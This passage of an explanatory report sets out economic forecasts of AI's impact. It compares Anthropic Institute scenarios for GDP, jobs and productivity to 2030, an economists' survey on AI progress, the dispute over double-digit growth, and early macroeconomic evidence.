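If this argument is right, a steady rise in task scores could precede a sudden change in the economy, and a forecaster extending the trend would miss it. Most benchmarks give one agent one task. A few long research projects have had an agent supervise others, but coordinating a company is much harder. The argument is theoretical, and nobody knows where the second threshold lies or how close present systems are to it.

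### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' model uses assumptions about AI to project output and jobs up to 2030. It treats management, professional, sales and office workers, 62.4% of the total, as doing cognitive work that AI can affect, and everybody else as doing work that it can't.

For a task such as reviewing contracts, the economic model uses four inputs: whether AI can help with the task, what share of reviews people actually do with AI, how much cheaper AI makes each of those reviews, and what share of them AI does outright. When AI does a review outright, work moves from people to capital, such as data centres. In the model, some displaced workers move to newly created cognitive tasks, while others have to look for non-cognitive jobs, which takes time. Wages for cognitive work fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so unemployment rises.

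All three scenarios start from the estimates that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it 10% of the times they did those tasks. By these estimates, people used AI in 1.4% of all work.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
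| Resulting share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Result in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
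| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues do not use a benchmark to set the pace of their scenarios. The 14% comes from records of how people use Claude at work. The 10% is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey, in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. The starting values for the productivity gains come from field trials. For 2030, Korinek and colleagues chose values that span the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, then joined them to the 2026 estimates with smooth curves. The share of work done with AI has to double about every 28 months to reach the modest scenario and every nine or ten months to reach the extreme one. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, but the model does not convert one rate into the other.

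The model multiplies AI's ability by its use, so AI that can affect twice as many tasks has no more economic impact if people use it half as often. According to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anton Korinek, who heads this research at Anthropic, told a radio station that impressive AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. In a survey of 10,980 US adults, the median respondent's answers implied that AI will be able to affect 44% of the economy's tasks by 2030, which is close to the extreme scenario. But respondents expected much less use and automation than that scenario assumes, so the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario.

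The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, with similar inputs and a TFP gain of 0.7%, but the gain comes by 2030 rather than over ten years. GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because AI also leads firms to invest in more capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1% and GDP by 8.3%. Anyone comparing published figures needs to check whether they refer to TFP or GDP.

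Some results depend heavily on inputs other than AI's abilities. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9.7% higher than without AI. If investors are much slower to supply capital than the model assumes, wages are 9.2% lower, and if capital is available without limit, they are 30.1% higher. Even with a perfect measure of AI's abilities, a forecaster would be unsure whether AI would raise or lower average wages.

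Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how people see AI's effects, but it published its reviewers' objections. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understates what the data already show, or that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

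### How far capability moves economists' forecasts

Karger and colleagues used a survey to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

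Respondents read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The parts about software were fairly precise:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days or less.
- **Rapid progress:** no freelance software engineer can outperform AI.

The scenarios also covered research, writing, robots and self-driving cars. An ability counted only if AI could exercise it about as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios described only AI's abilities, and respondents had to judge how widely people would use them.

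These descriptions are closer to benchmarks than anything in the productivity formula, and METR's results can be compared with them. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours implies that it would succeed on roughly 80% of METR's eight-hour tasks, if its success rate falls with task length as other models' rates typically have. On those tests, AI has passed the slow scenario's mark for software four years early. But METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and an 80% success rate may not be reliable enough.

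On average, economists assigned a 39% probability to slow AI progress, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. Their median forecasts of annual GDP growth varied much less across these scenarios than the descriptions of AI did.

| Economists' median forecast | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| If progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |

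With slow progress, economists expected growth of 2.0% for the earlier period. That period is a poor test of how much capable AI would raise growth, because it ends before AI reaches the abilities described. In the later period, the economy has fifteen years or more to adapt, yet economists expected AI that surpasses people at most work to add only one percentage point to growth. The AI specialists expected growth of 5.3% in that case. The reason economists gave most often was slow adoption, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

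Karger and colleagues then broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of GDP growth for the earlier period. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3% of it, and disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16.1%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Knowing which scenario would happen would remove only about 5% of the variation, so better benchmarks are unlikely to settle the economic debate.

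The 5% is probably too low, because "rapid progress" has no upper limit. Two economists who both assume it may have very different AI systems in mind, and the calculation counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, since respondents' written explanations described broadly similar technology. They also suggest that the historical growth figures shown in the survey may have pulled answers towards past growth rates. Still, a separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability and made almost the same economic forecasts.

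### The dispute over double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way.

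A growth rate implies a future level of income. An economy that grows 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. At 10% a year, it quadruples in that time. At 16.6%, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. People who find 15% growth plausible may not have considered that it would make a country several times richer before today's infants finish school.

Moll and Imas then list five conditions that they think must all hold for double-digit growth:

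1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and not on personal care, land or other things that stay scarce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 60% chance of being met, there would be about an 8% chance that all five held. The 60% figure is only illustrative, and the conditions are probably not independent, since AI good enough to meet the first would be more likely to meet the fifth.

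Growth theory gives the other side a serious argument, which Moll and Imas themselves explain. Growth is slow today partly because people are scarce. If capital earns 40% of income, doubling the number of machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 32% (2^0.4 = 1.32). If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. Part of that output could pay for more machines, and so on without diminishing returns. The growth rate would then be

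growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Each dollar of capital now produces about 29 cents of output a year. With 25% of output invested and 5% depreciation, the formula gives growth of about 2%. If AI raised output per dollar of capital to 60 cents, growth would be 10% a year while those conditions lasted. Automated research would raise growth further because the machines would get better as well as more numerous.

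The theory doesn't rule this out, and past growth rates are weak evidence against it, since no earlier technology could replace people at nearly every task. But this outcome requires AI to do nearly every task, including physical work. A few tasks that only people can do would become the bottleneck, as in the calculation where unlimited productivity on 7.2% of costs raised TFP by only 16%.

The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario suggests that Moll and Imas's list is too strict for a short burst of growth. In that scenario, GDP grows 15.4% in a single year, although only 30% of work is done with AI and faster research adds almost nothing. The growth comes from firms adopting AI quickly, so it can't continue once they have finished. Moll and Imas have the stronger argument about growth that lasts 15 years. Whether a short burst is possible depends mostly on whether the share of work done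 with AI can rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years. Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, a limit that growth in the extreme scenario would narrowly exceed.

### What the economy shows so far

The clearest effect of AI in economic statistics comes from building it. A Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues describes a sharp rise in spending on data centres and chips, which has raised prices for parts such as memory and been large enough to increase headline inflation. According to EconoTimes, Jason Furman, a former White House economist, says the construction and rising stock prices have clearly supported demand.

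Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside later proves useful, so growth during an investment boom is weak evidence that high benchmark scores lead to productive work. EconoTimes reports that Furman sees early signs of a small gain in productivity but calls the evidence debatable.

AI adoption is growing quickly, but Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on employment are small and mixed, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly from causes that predate generative AI. Carollo and colleagues still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They cite METR's measurements as evidence that models keep improving, but add that such measurements are hard to convert into estimates of real-world productivity.

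Small effects are what every one of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios predicts for this stage. Putting the assumptions into the model's equations gives these gains in TFP since 2024:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Start of 2028 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Start of 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

Total factor productivity (TFP) normally grows by about 1% a year and fluctuates from year to year, so no statistician could have told these scenarios apart in mid-2026. Most of Carollo and colleagues' analysis dates from June 2026. Finding no clear effect on productivity at that time gave economists almost no information about which scenario the country was in.

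For the same reason, small economic effects do not show that the benchmarks are wrong. If AI were used in 1.4% of work and made that work free, the formula would give a TFP gain of only 1.7%. With so little use, AI would barely have affected national statistics even if it were as capable as its benchmark scores suggest.

Low use of AI can partly reflect limits in its ability. Some firms hold back because of privacy rules or old software, but others may have tried AI and found that it could not do their work. National figures don't show which reason applies, but firms' own records could if they included how often employees accept AI's work and how long they spend correcting it.

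For the same reason, forecasters also can't count today's small effects as evidence of large later ones. A technology that will never matter much and one that is about to spread quickly look alike at this stage. If the extreme scenario is right, the difference should be visible by early 2028, when the TFP gain would be about two percentage points larger than in the modest scenario. The modest and substantial scenarios would still be less than half a point apart then, and forecasters probably couldn't distinguish them until the end of the decade.
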